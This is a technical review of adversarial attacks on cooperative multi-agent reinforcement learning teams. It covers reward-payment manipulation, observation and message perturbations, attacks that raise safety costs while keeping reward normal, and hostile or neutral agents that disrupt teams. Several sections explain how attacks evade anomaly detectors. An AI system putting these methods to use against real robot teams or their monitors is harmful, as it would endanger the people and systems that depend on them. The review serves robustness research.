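- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma:** two agents each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defection is better by 1 in any single round, whatever the other agent does.
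- **Stag Hunt:** catching a stag earns 5 but needs every agent at once, while anyone can catch a hare for 1. If a failed stag hunt earns nothing, an agent should join only when it believes that the others will all come with a probability above one in five.

The main method under attack, Learned Incentive Optimization, tries to solve such dilemmas by letting agents pay each other. Each agent learns how much reward to send to the others, so that agent $j$ receives

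$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^{i \to j}$$

where the first term comes from the environment and the second is the sum of its teammates' payments. A robot that waits at the door can reward the one that goes to the lever.

PIMbot puts one hostile robot into this system while the others are still learning. In the first of its two ways of manipulating payments, the robot ignores incoming payments but continues to send its own. It earned more than its teammates, but the team also learned the task faster. Training time in the Escape Room fell from 20,000 episodes to 12,500 with two robots, and from 14,000 to 10,500 with four robots when two were needed at the lever. Li and colleagues explain that the others can adapt more easily to a robot that stops reacting to payments. In a test that measured only the team's learning speed, this attack would look like an improvement.

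The second way is to send every teammate a constant reward of 50, which is more than the environment gives for any action. The robots had some success during about 1,800 episodes of exploration, but then their success rate fell to nearly zero. According to Li and colleagues, the constant reward swamps the other rewards and suppresses exploration. That may be only part of the explanation. In an episode of fixed length, a reward that arrives whatever a robot does should not change which action is best. But if an escape ends the episode, a robot that leaves early gains 10 and loses further rewards of 50, so staying in the room becomes the better choice.

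The hostile robot can also do harm through its actions. When it stood idle, success fell to zero in the two-robot task and in the four-robot task with three needed at the lever. With four robots and two needed at the lever, the others still reached the best possible result. The task needs $M$ robots at the lever and one at the door, so a team of $N$ robots can spare one only if $N - 1 \geq M + 1$. A robot that learned to minimise the team's reward had much the same effect, and the team with a spare robot again succeeded.

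The framework's adaptive version combines both kinds of manipulation. At each update it weighs two goals, increasing the hostile robot's lead over the others and pushing the team's total reward up or down. Li and colleagues also tested it against Reciprocators, a newer method that encourages agents to return each other's favours. Without an attack, success was around 80 to 90 per cent in all three games. Under attack, it fell to nearly zero in the Stag Hunt and below 10 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It stayed below 30 per cent in the Escape Room even with a spare robot, so the spare protected the team much less against active interference than against idleness.

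The Stag Hunt result is weaker evidence than it looks because the rules require every agent to be present. Any member, even a scripted robot, could therefore prevent all success by hunting hares. The Escape Room with a spare robot is the more informative test because the attack had to disrupt agents that could have succeeded without the hostile one.

All the robots in these experiments were simulated. In the hardware part of the study, the neural networks ran on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of the kind that robots carry, while the environment ran on another machine. The study reported the board's processor load and temperature. The attack made processor load peak higher and more often but did not overload the board. This shows that a robot's computer could run the attack, but not whether the attack would work among physical robots.

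### Safety as a separate cost

In safe MARL, the simulator counts dangerous events separately from task reward. Each agent $i$ has a safety cost with a limit $c^i$, and training looks for a joint policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C^i(\pi) \leq c^i \text{ for every } i$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C^i$ is the same kind of sum for agent $i$'s cost. The limit often forces a team to give up some reward. A driver who must keep a safe distance, for example, arrives later than one who doesn't.

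An attacker can exploit this trade-off. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the MinMax attack, which alters the observations of a few agents to raise the team's safety cost while its reward stays near normal. At every step it first chooses the actions that it wants the attacked agents to take:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}^{\star} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}} \; \min_{\boldsymbol{\nu}} \; Q\big(s, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{U}} + \boldsymbol{\nu}\big)$$

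Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of attacked agents, $\mathcal{U}$ is the rest of the team and $Q$ is a critic's estimate of future cost. The term $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ is a limited adjustment by the unaffected agents, such as braking when a neighbour swerves. The attack first searches for actions that remain harmful even when the unaffected agents make the most helpful adjustment. In a second stage, it searches within the perturbation budget for false observations that make the attacked agents' own policies produce those actions.

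A variant called MinMax-R uses the reward critic instead of the cost critic. It steers agents towards actions with high predicted reward, which also raises the cost because safety training had discouraged some of the most rewarding actions.

Zhu and colleagues tested both variants on a simulated robot-hand task shared by six agents. The table shows results for the variant that maximises cost, with three agents under attack and a budget of 0.06. Each row is for a team trained with a different safe-learning algorithm.

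| Training algorithm | Reward, clean | Reward, attacked | Cost, clean | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.8 |
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |

The reward rose in every row, by 0.3 to 2.1 per cent. A tester who recorded only reward would conclude that the attack had failed, or even helped. The MAPPO-Lag team earned 101 per cent of its reward without the attack, while its cost rose from zero to 21.4.

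Combining reward and cost into one score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For the MAPPO-Lag team, the attack added 7.9 to the reward and 21.4 to the cost. If the designer had weighted the cost by less than about 0.37 and subtracted it from the reward, the combined score would still have gone up. Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring cost alongside reward and looking for cases where the observed cost exceeds the predicted cost, but this catches only the dangers that the designer included in the cost.

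Costs varied considerably between episodes. MAPPO-Lag's average cost of 21.4 has a standard deviation of 9.6, and the strongest rival attack reached 18.6, so the lead over that rival is not very secure. On MACPO, random noise in three agents' observations produced a cost of 128.8, practically the same as MinMax's 129.8. But the noise also reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, which would make it easier to notice, so MinMax's advantage against that team was mostly that it was harder to detect.

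Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost from a single attacked step. The limit is proportional to the perturbation budget and to the square of the number of attacked agents, so it is nine times higher for three agents than for one. In the robot-hand results, the extra cost grew by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.2. Attacking more agents clearly raises the cost, but the squared term describes the worst case and predicts typical cases poorly.

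The attack is white-box and needs access to the critics as well as the policies. Deployed agents run without critics, so a real attacker would have to steal the critics from the developer or train substitutes. The attack also took about 0.6 seconds per step on the researchers' computer. A simulator can be paused for that long between steps, but the attack would be too slow to use on a robot hand that corrects its grip many times a second.

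### What the attacker is trying to achieve

The most common choice is to reward the attacker with the negative of the team's reward, $r^{\text{att}} = -r^{\text{team}}$, so the attacker gains whatever the team loses. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues used this kind of goal in their 2020 StarCraft attack. This reward is easy to set up because the simulator already computes the team's reward, and with it the attacker searches directly for the largest fall in the team's return.

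An attacker trained to minimise the team's return is also affected by the quirks of the team's reward. Suppose such an attacker in 2s3z can choose between two methods. The first makes the team lose every battle narrowly, for a return of 15.9. The second has no effect in three battles out of four, but in the fourth the team never lands a hit, which brings the average return down to 15. The attacker will choose the second method because the return is lower, even though the team still wins 75 per cent of its battles and the first method would have reduced its win rate to zero. An attacker trained on the sparse reward would make the opposite choice, but it might learn slowly because it gets no reward for an attack that almost turns a win into a defeat.

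Some attackers have goals other than reducing the team's reward. The selfish robot in PIMbot is designed to increase its own share of the reward, and ruining a team it benefits from would not serve that goal. The MinMax attack aims to cause safety violations. The team's reward rose under the behaviour it found, so training an attacker to reduce reward would have given it little incentive to find that behaviour.

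Some attackers use no reward and target cooperation directly. Lee and colleagues choose which observations to hide and which actions to alter so as to reduce the mutual information between two groups of teammates, which is how much one group's actions reveal about what the other group sees and does. They argue that earlier attacks that choose whichever action has the lowest estimated value may miss failures caused by a breakdown in how agents respond to each other.

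Andam and colleagues train a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then look for small changes that make the predictions as wrong as possible. This needs no reward signal, so an outsider could do it without knowing the team's goal. However, disagreement between agents is only a stand-in for harm, because robots that work separately can do their jobs without agreeing.

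The delays in Level-Based Foraging came from an attack designed to make agents disagree. Such an attack should do most damage where all agents must act on the same item, so part of the gap between the ordinary and cooperative tasks may reflect the attacker's goal as well as the reward. An attacker that minimised return directly might find a different weakness in the ordinary tasks. A team trained to withstand one of these attackers could still be vulnerable to the other.

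## How does corrupting observations or messages break a team?

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that picks a harmful action for one agent, then falsifies that agent's observation until the agent takes that action. Researchers have since tried to do as much damage with less access to the team.

### One Stalker in 2020

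The attack targeted one of the two Stalkers in a QMIX team playing the SMAC battle 2s3z. The Stalker's four teammates kept their trained policies and received correct observations.

For the first step, the attacker could pick the action that QMIX's central network rates worst for the team. Lin and colleagues argue that this rating is unreliable, because training assumes that every agent takes its best action and the network predicts poorly when one doesn't. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a new policy for the Stalker to minimize the team's return. To measure how much harm each method of choosing actions could do, they first let each one control the Stalker directly for 500 games.

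| What the Stalker does | Average return | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Acts at random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Takes the worst action by QMIX's team estimate | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Takes the worst action by its own estimate | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Follows the learned harmful policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Follows the learned policy with a penalty for hard targets | 9.35 | 0% |

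The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9 per cent rather than 99.80, but the difference is too small to matter when the rate falls to zero.

The random Stalker matters much more. With it, the team loses almost every battle and 8.90 points of return, about 84 per cent of the 10.65 points lost under the most harmful policy. The two sides in 2s3z are evenly matched, and a team that loses one useful fighter out of five apparently has no margin left. A win rate of zero on this map therefore shows that the team can't spare a Stalker, but is little evidence of how clever the attack was. A run with the Stalker removed altogether would have been a useful comparison.

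Replays are consistent with this. Under the learned policy, the Stalker leaves its team at once and hides until the others are nearly beaten. It then walks towards the enemy and usually dies while backing away. What the attacker gains from this last part is unclear, since SMAC's default reward doesn't penalise casualties. Lin and colleagues only sometimes saw the Stalker lure teammates away. Most of the damage seems to come from the team being one fighter short. This is a weaker effect than in the gathering task, where three healthy robots followed a misled one towards the wall.

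### From a harmful action to a false observation

Some harmful actions are hard to induce because the victim rates them far below its favourite. Lin and colleagues added a regularisation term, a penalty that steers the attacker's policy away from such targets during training. In simplified notation, the training loss is

$$L = \sum \Big[\big(y - Q_{\text{att}}(o,a)\big)^2 + \lambda\, d^2\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary learning error, the gap between the attacker's estimate $Q_{\text{att}}$ of an action's worth and a better estimate $y$ that uses the reward that followed. In the second part, $d$ is the difference in value between the victim's best action and the target action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the Stalker values shooting at 5.0, stepping back at 4.8 and walking away at 1.0. Then $d^2$ is 0.04 for stepping back and 16 for walking away, so the attacker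 should target walking away only when it would do a lot of harm.

The next step is to change the observation, a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. The standard fast gradient method changes every number slightly in whichever direction favours the attacker. Lin and colleagues instead adapted a saliency method, which looks for the few numbers that matter most. They found that changing a single number rarely helps, because it tends to raise or lower the values of all actions together. For example, a higher reading for the Stalker's own health may make every action look better.

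Their method therefore changes two numbers at a time. For entries $i$ and $j$, let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the rate at which the target action's value rises when both entries increase, and let $\beta_{ij}$ be the same rate summed over all the other actions. The saliency score is

$$S_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\alpha_{ij}\,\beta_{ij} & \text{if } \alpha_{ij}\,\beta_{ij} < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

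A pair scores above zero only if it moves the target action and the rest in opposite directions. Suppose one entry has rates of +0.5 for the target and +0.2 for the rest, and another has −0.1 and −0.6. Each entry alone moves both in the same direction, but together they give $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = -0.4$ and a score of 0.16. The method picks the highest-scoring of the 4,560 possible pairs and raises both entries if $\alpha$ is positive, or lowers both if it is negative. It repeats this until the Stalker's preferred action changes to the target or the search reaches its limit. If the search fails, the method starts again with larger steps.

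This attack cut the team's return from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate to zero. The loss of 10.62 points nearly matches the 10.65 from controlling the Stalker directly. An iterated version of the fast gradient method, aimed at the action the Stalker rates worst, changed the observation more than twice as much but did less harm than random actions would have. It lowered the return by 8.36 points and left a win rate of 7.33 per cent.

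The penalty for hard targets had a modest effect. Without it, the saliency attack lowered the return by 10.54 points and needed a change about 8 per cent larger.

Lin and colleagues measure the size of a change by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries, and theirs averaged 8.33. A total of about 8 could come from changing each of 96 entries by less than 0.09, or from moving just four entries from one end of their range to the other. Because the method concentrates its changes on a few entries, the average L1 norm doesn't show that the attack would be hard to notice.

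### Attackers with less access

In its first step, the 2020 attacker needed many games in which it controlled the victim and saw the team's reward. In its second, it needed the victim's network weights. The attacks in three later papers each avoid some of these requirements. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces c-MBA, which learns a model of the environment instead of a harmful policy. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdapAM, which learns to copy the victims by watching them. The attack by Andam and colleagues needs neither the weights nor a copy of the victims.

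| Attack | Victims' weights | What the attacker collects beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack | Needed | Games with control of the victim, and the team's reward |
| c-MBA | Needed | 1 million transitions; 200,000 worked about as well in one test |
| AdapAM | Not needed | Observations paired with actions, the full state and the team's reward |
| Misalign (Andam and colleagues) | Not needed | Observations from 1,000 to 5,000 steps |
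| Hadamard (Andam and colleagues) | Not needed | Nothing beyond the number of agents and the size and range of their observations |

**c-MBA** trains a network $f$ to predict the next state from the current state and the team's actions. The attacker also picks a failure state $s_{\text{fail}}$, such as a robot lying on the ground. At each step it searches for the change $\delta$ to the victims' observations that brings the predicted next state closest to failure:

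$$\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \; \text{distance}\Big(f\big(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t(\delta)\big),\; s_{\text{fail}}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t(\delta)$ are the actions that the team would take after the change. An attacker who doesn't know what failure looks like can use the state that followed the lowest reward in its data. In the MuJoCo tests, this did as well as a failure state chosen by an expert, or better.

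Pham and colleagues tested c-MBA on jointed robots from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, including Ant, a four-legged robot with one agent per leg. At a budget of 0.05, an attack on one leg lowered the reward about six times as much as Gaussian noise and nine times as much as uniform noise. It also lowered the reward 66 per cent more than a version of the 2020 attack, which Pham and colleagues had to adapt themselves because the original was designed for a list of moves, not continuous forces.

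The advantage was less consistent in the particle environment. c-MBA did only slightly better than random noise with two agents under attack, but much better with three.

An attack can work even with a poor model of the environment. On Ant, the best model had a prediction error of 0.33, while a model trained briefly on 200,000 transitions had an error of 0.79 and an untrained network had 1.24. Attacks using the two trained models did similar damage, probably because the attacker only needs to know roughly which way to push the robot.

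Both the 2020 method and that of Pham and colleagues assume the attacker has a copy of the environment to practise in. Pham and colleagues object that the 2020 method may require full control of all the agents, which a real attacker may not have. But part of their data comes from a policy that acts at random, and an attacker could collect such data from a working team only by taking control of it.

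The 2020 attack always targeted the same agent. c-MBA can also learn which agents to attack at each step. On a version of HalfCheetah with six agents, learned selection lowered the reward by 33 per cent more than attacking fixed agents and 80 per cent more than choosing them at random. A greedy method tried every possible set of victims and chose the one expected to move the team furthest towards failure in the next step. It did worse than learned selection and often worse than the best fixed choice, so looking only one step ahead is apparently a poor way to choose victims.

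### Copying the victims

AdapAM first trains a proxy for each agent, a network that imitates how the real agent responds to observations. It also trains a second network to distinguish the proxy's actions from the real agent's, and the proxy improves until their actions are hard to tell apart. The attacker then uses the proxy to compute false observations and shows them to the real agent.

A separate policy learns to attack the team. At every step, it takes the state of the environment as input, picks one agent, and then picks a harmful action to make that agent take. Choosing the agent and the action separately keeps the search manageable.

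Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with the 2020 method, which attacks one fixed victim, and with random noise added to every agent's observations. The table shows the win rates of QMIX teams in four StarCraft II battles when they were attacked at every step.

| Battle | Agents | No attack | AdapAM, one agent at a time | 2020 method, one fixed agent | Random noise, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
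| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 0% | 32% | 6% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 22% | 43% | 16% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% | 28% | 47% | 23% |

Teams attacked with the 2020 method won no battles on 2s3z, but here they still won between a quarter and a half. That fits the suspicion that 2s3z is unusually fragile, although the reimplementation may also be weaker than the original.

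Random noise did more damage than AdapAM in the two largest battles and nearly as much in the other battles. But the comparison favoured the noise, which affected every agent and whose largest change to any one entry was two to three times AdapAM's. The study also tested football and particle environments. AdapAM lowered the reward more than the noise did in six of the eight tasks overall, sometimes by very little.

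AdapAM's clearer advantage is stealth. Chen and colleagues ran a detector that learns how agents normally act and flags unusual behaviour. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 against random noise and 0.36 to 0.71 against AdapAM, with its lowest scores in the largest battles.

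Chen and colleagues describe their setting as strict black-box, with access only to observations and actions, but the attack seems to require more than that. The policy that picks the victim takes in the full state, and its training needs the team's reward. The threat model also lets the attacker control a victim's actions during training. AdapAM alters one agent at a time but can switch victims at any step, so the attacker needs access to every agent's observations.

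### Attacks without a copy

The Misalign attack makes agents' observations hard to predict from those of their teammates. With $f$ as the prediction network, it solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big\| f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\|^2$$

$o_{-i}$ stands for the observations of all agents except $i$. The search takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, in the direction that increases the error fastest.

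Andam and colleagues tested this on 22 tasks and compared it with a white-box attack and with an imitation attack based on a substitute policy. In StarCraft II, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets in five of the six battles, and in two of them it came close to the white-box attack. In the warehouse, the new attacks came close to the imitation attack on all but one task. In six of ten foraging tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack.

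Misalign depends on agents seeing some of the same things. When each robot sees only the squares next to it, its teammates' views reveal little about its own, so the prediction network has little to learn. In the foraging tasks with restricted views, the blind Hadamard attack did at least as well as Misalign.

The Hadamard attacker never reads an observation. It adds a fixed pattern of increases and decreases to each agent's input, all of size $\epsilon$, and chooses the patterns so that any two agents' inputs shift in perpendicular directions. For four agents with four entries each, the patterns are

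$$\epsilon\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

with one row per agent. Any two rows agree in exactly half of their entries. Andam and colleagues use perpendicular shifts because opposite ones only work for a pair. A third agent can't move in the opposite direction to both of the others.

In the foraging and warehouse tasks, the Hadamard attack consistently did more damage than the most harmful of several kinds of random noise tested at each budget. It did so in foraging even though its construction only works for certain sizes and leaves the remaining entries unchanged. For a foraging agent with 15 entries, the attack never changes 7 of them.

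In three of the six StarCraft battles, though, the patterns were hardly better than noise. This may be partly because random patterns over many entries are already close to perpendicular, but warehouse observations are about as long and the attack worked there.

Andam and colleagues also use the prediction network to choose victims. They first attack the agents whose observations it predicts best, because the team shares those agents' information most widely. When they combined this choice with Hadamard patterns, the return fell further than with randomly chosen victims. The extra fall averaged 11.5 per cent of the normal return in foraging and about 6 per cent in the warehouse and StarCraft II. It reached 58 per cent in one foraging task that needs every agent.

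### The same battle in 2026

Researchers still use the 2020 set-up of Lin and colleagues. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) attack the same target, a QMIX team on 2s3z, through the observations of one Stalker. Their method, AAT, is mainly a single-agent attack, and they use the StarCraft test to see whether it also works on a team.

Earlier attacks often compute each false observation independently of the previous ones. AAT generates them with a transformer that uses the states, actions and earlier changes from the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, so it could keep a Stalker walking in one direction instead of turning it around at every step.

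AAT learns from recorded attacks, many of them mediocre. To pick out the useful parts, it estimates each change's advantage $A$, which is how much more harm the change did than usual in that situation. It then shrinks extreme estimates:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

However large $A$ becomes, $\tilde{A}$ stays below $1/\lambda$, so one wild overestimate can't dominate the attack.

He et al. report that AAT lowered the team's return further than the 2020 method. They call that method FGSMLW, which fits the iterated gradient version aimed at the Stalker's worst action. If they tested that version, they compared AAT with the attack that made the team lose 8.36 points, not with the saliency attack that made it lose 10.62.

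The map also leaves little room to measure progress in attacks. Random actions reduce the return to 11.10, and the most harmful policy of 2020 reduced it to 9.35, so any improvement from six years of better attacks would have to be detected within a gap of less than two points. A battle that the team could still win without one of its members would be much more informative.

### Corrupted messages

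An agent's neural network receives messages as extra numbers alongside its own sensor readings, so the gradient methods used to corrupt observations also work on messages. But a team of $N$ agents can send up to $N \times N$ messages at every step, and the attacker has to choose which to alter.

The simplest way to attack a team's communication is to corrupt messages at random. In the attack model of *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), the attacker can alter each message with probability $p$, by any amount, and the agents don't know which messages have been altered. With $p = 0.1$, about a tenth of the messages are false at each step, but many of those may be messages that no agent needed.

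Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, choose more carefully. Their attacker alters messages to one victim at a time and has access to the agents' weights. It computes how strongly its own objective would respond to a small change in each number of a message, and adds up the absolute values:

$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

where $m_{ij,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, and $L$ is the attacker's objective. This one score settles three choices:

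1. **Message:** for each agent, take the $k$ incoming messages with the highest scores.
2. **Victim:** attack the agent whose chosen messages have the highest total.
3. **Timing:** attack only when that total is above a set threshold.

Suppose the attacker may alter one message per step and waits unless a message's score reaches a threshold of 2. If robot 1's most sensitive message scores 0.9 and robot 2's scores 2.5, the attacker alters robot 2's message.

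Standen and colleagues also change the attacker's goal. Attacks usually try to make the victim take any action other than its preferred one, but this may achieve nothing if the second choice is just as good, as when a robot can pass a pillar on either side. One alternative pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst. The other raises the probability of every action in proportion to how far it falls below the best one, which reduces the potential harm but makes the attack more likely to succeed.

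The tests covered 30 scenarios, using five versions of three tasks (finding a way across a grid, hunting prey and driving through a junction). In some scenarios the agents shared their complete observations, and in others they used RIAL, a method in which agents learn what to send. The new attack did the most damage in half of the scenarios, where it beat rival attacks by an average of 42 per cent, so its typical gain across all 30 must be smaller. Choosing messages by score worked at least as well as choosing them at random for every team, which is probably the firmest result.

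Some teams did better under attack than without it. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams were less well trained than their method assumes. If an agent wrongly rates a good action as its worst, an attacker who pushes it towards that action helps the team. This is a reason to check that a team plays well before measuring how much an attack harms it.

### Which false readings could occur outside a simulator?

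All these attacks on observations treat the input as a list of numbers that the attacker can change independently, but real readings depend on each other. For example, SMAC gives an agent both the distance to each visible unit and that unit's relative position. If an enemy is 3 units east and 4 units north, the distance must be 5. The saliency attack can raise the distance to 6 without changing the position. No real object could produce that reading, and a one-line check would catch it.

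Some entries in a SMAC observation, such as a unit's type, can take only a few values. Lin and colleagues' main attack treats these entries as continuous, so it can give them impossible values. When they repeated the experiment and changed only the truly continuous entries, they noticed no major difference. But distance and position are both continuous, so the second attack could still produce a distance that contradicts the position.

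Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deliver a false observation by sticking a printed patch on a robot's camera. But their StarCraft and particle agents receive lists of positions and other quantities, not camera images. AdapAM also computes a new change at each step, whereas a patch stays the same unless someone replaces it.

Andam and colleagues' comparison with GPS spoofing is accurate about the attacker's lack of knowledge but not about the form of the error. A false GPS signal shifts a robot's estimate of its own position, and everything the robot calculates from that estimate shifts consistently. A Hadamard pattern raises some entries and lowers others regardless of what they measure. A fairer test of spoofing would give each gathering robot a different, consistent shift in position, which would be easy to do in a simulator.

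Altered messages are a more plausible threat than altered observations. A message is a list of numbers in transit, and an attacker who controls the radio link or the sender can change those numbers at will. Standard cryptographic checks let a receiver reject a message that was changed on the way, but they don't help if the attacker has taken over the sender. The attack by Standen and colleagues also assumes white-box access, which is less plausible because an outsider on the network would not normally have the agents' weights.

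Attacks that falsify observations are now fast enough to use against many robots. He and colleagues report that AAT takes about 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds to produce a false observation in single-agent tasks.

The attacker's position is the hardest thing to justify. To rewrite any set of observation entries at every step, the attacker must sit between the sensors and the policy, most likely inside the robot's computer. Lin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that an intruder may gain access to one machine in a distributed system. But an intruder with that much access could probably also send commands to the motors, and in their experiment false observations did no more harm than direct control.

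An attacker might still prefer false observations because they may be harder to detect. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the detector scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an attack that controls a fixed agent directly, and lower against AdapAM in all eight tasks. AdapAM can switch victims, which may explain part of the difference, so the result doesn't show that a false observation is harder to detect than a false command to the same agent.

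## What can a hostile participant do through its actions alone?

An attacker that uses an adversarial policy enters its own robot in the task, so it doesn't need to break into anyone's computer. The robot can only do what every other participant can do, such as move, push or stand in the way, and the victims observe it through working sensors.

### Freezing the victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced the method in games between two simulated robots. The attacker controls one player, $\alpha$, and trains it against a frozen victim, $\nu$. The victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ then becomes part of the environment's transition probabilities:

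$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T\big(s, (a_\alpha, a_\nu), s'\big)$$

Here $T$ gives the transition probabilities of the two-player game, and $T_\alpha$ gives those that the attacker faces. What remains is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, in which the attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\alpha(s_t, a_{\alpha,t}, s_{t+1})\right]$$

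An attacker who knows the game's physics exactly still can't calculate the transition function $T_\alpha$, because it doesn't know the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. It has to learn by playing many games. If the victim has a memory, as it does in three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the state $s$ also includes the contents of that memory, which the attacker can't observe.

Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the victim's policy is fixed. Developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop training it, since further training could introduce new faults.

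### A blocker that never stands up

The victims were humanoid and four-legged robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. They trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

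In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The table shows how often the blocker won. In the last column, the runner was always shown the same typical starting position for the blocker instead of its actual position, so it couldn't see what the blocker was doing.

| Blocker | Normal runner | Runner that cannot see the blocker |
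|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | 1% |

The adversarial blocker wins by dropping to the ground in a contorted position, after which the runner falls over without being touched. The same blocker almost never beats a runner that can't see it, so its success must come from what the runner observes. Strange behaviour alone isn't enough, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

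Results were weaker in sumo, where a player that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two, less than the best normal opponents did.

The attack did badly against four-legged sumo players. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attack is easier when the attacker controls more of the numbers in the victim's observation. A humanoid attacker's joints supply 24 of these numbers, compared with 15 for a four-legged attacker. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could explain the result instead, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

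Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate to around 10 per cent. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over it. The runner's further training was still some progress, since the new blocker had to get physically in the way.

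### What changes when the victim is a team

These were all two-player contests in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues chose such games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving. In these contests, optimal play guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, so a heavy loss to a new opponent shows that the policy is flawed. Three robots trying to gather with a fourth have no comparable guarantee, because they cannot succeed if the fourth keeps driving away.

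With a team of victims, the attacker's environment contains several frozen policies:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \Big[\prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\Big]\, T\big(s, (a_\alpha, \mathbf{a}), s'\big)$$

The learning problem has the same form as before, but each robot's observation $o_i$ now usually includes its teammates, so a misled robot can mislead others that can't see the attacker. A team with a spare robot may still complete its task.

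An attack that takes over a team member, such as the adversarial minority influence attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, also deprives the team of that member's work. Peng, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such an attack may succeed for this reason alone. In their experiments, making one team member act at random severely raised the failure rate. The Stalker that moved at random in the 2020 StarCraft attack had much the same effect.

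### A bystander as the attacker

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by using neutral agents, which are neither teammates nor opponents of the victims. The attacker controls one or more of them and trains them with QMIX while all other agents' policies stay fixed. It has no access to the victims' weights, observations or rewards. During an episode it knows only what its own agents observe, but at the end it learns whether the victims succeeded and what condition they are in.

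Without the victims' reward, the attacker can't simply use its negative. Peng and colleagues instead list "failure paths", which are ways in which the victims' task can go wrong. For a car, these include a collision, a late arrival and driving against the traffic. A weighted sum of the failure paths could serve as the reward, but calculating it at every step would require a view of the whole environment. They therefore train a network $M$ with a memory to estimate the reward from the neutral agents' observations:

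$$L = \Big(R_{\text{end}} - \sum_{t} M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

$R_{\text{end}}$ is zero if the victims complete their task and large if they don't. Suppose it is 10 after a failure and the estimates for that episode add up to 7. The loss is then 9, and training pushes the estimates up. Over many episodes the network can learn which situations tend to precede failure, which gives the attacker useful feedback before the episode ends. In 8m, a StarCraft battle with eight Marines on each side, this reward lowered the victims' win rate by 80 per cent on average, compared with 20 per cent for a traditional reward design. With two attackers, training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million.

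In the StarCraft tests, the victims fight the scripted army as usual, but the map also has units from a third party that do the victims no direct harm. These units moved at random while the victims were training, so the victims were used to them. The highway test in Highway-env has three victim cars and the intersection test has one. Each test also has three hostile cars and two others.

| Task | Victims | Win rate, no attack | Win rate, attacked |
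|---|---|---|---|
| 1m | 1 Marine | 100% | 4% |
| 1c_vs_30zg | 1 Colossus | 100% | 10% |
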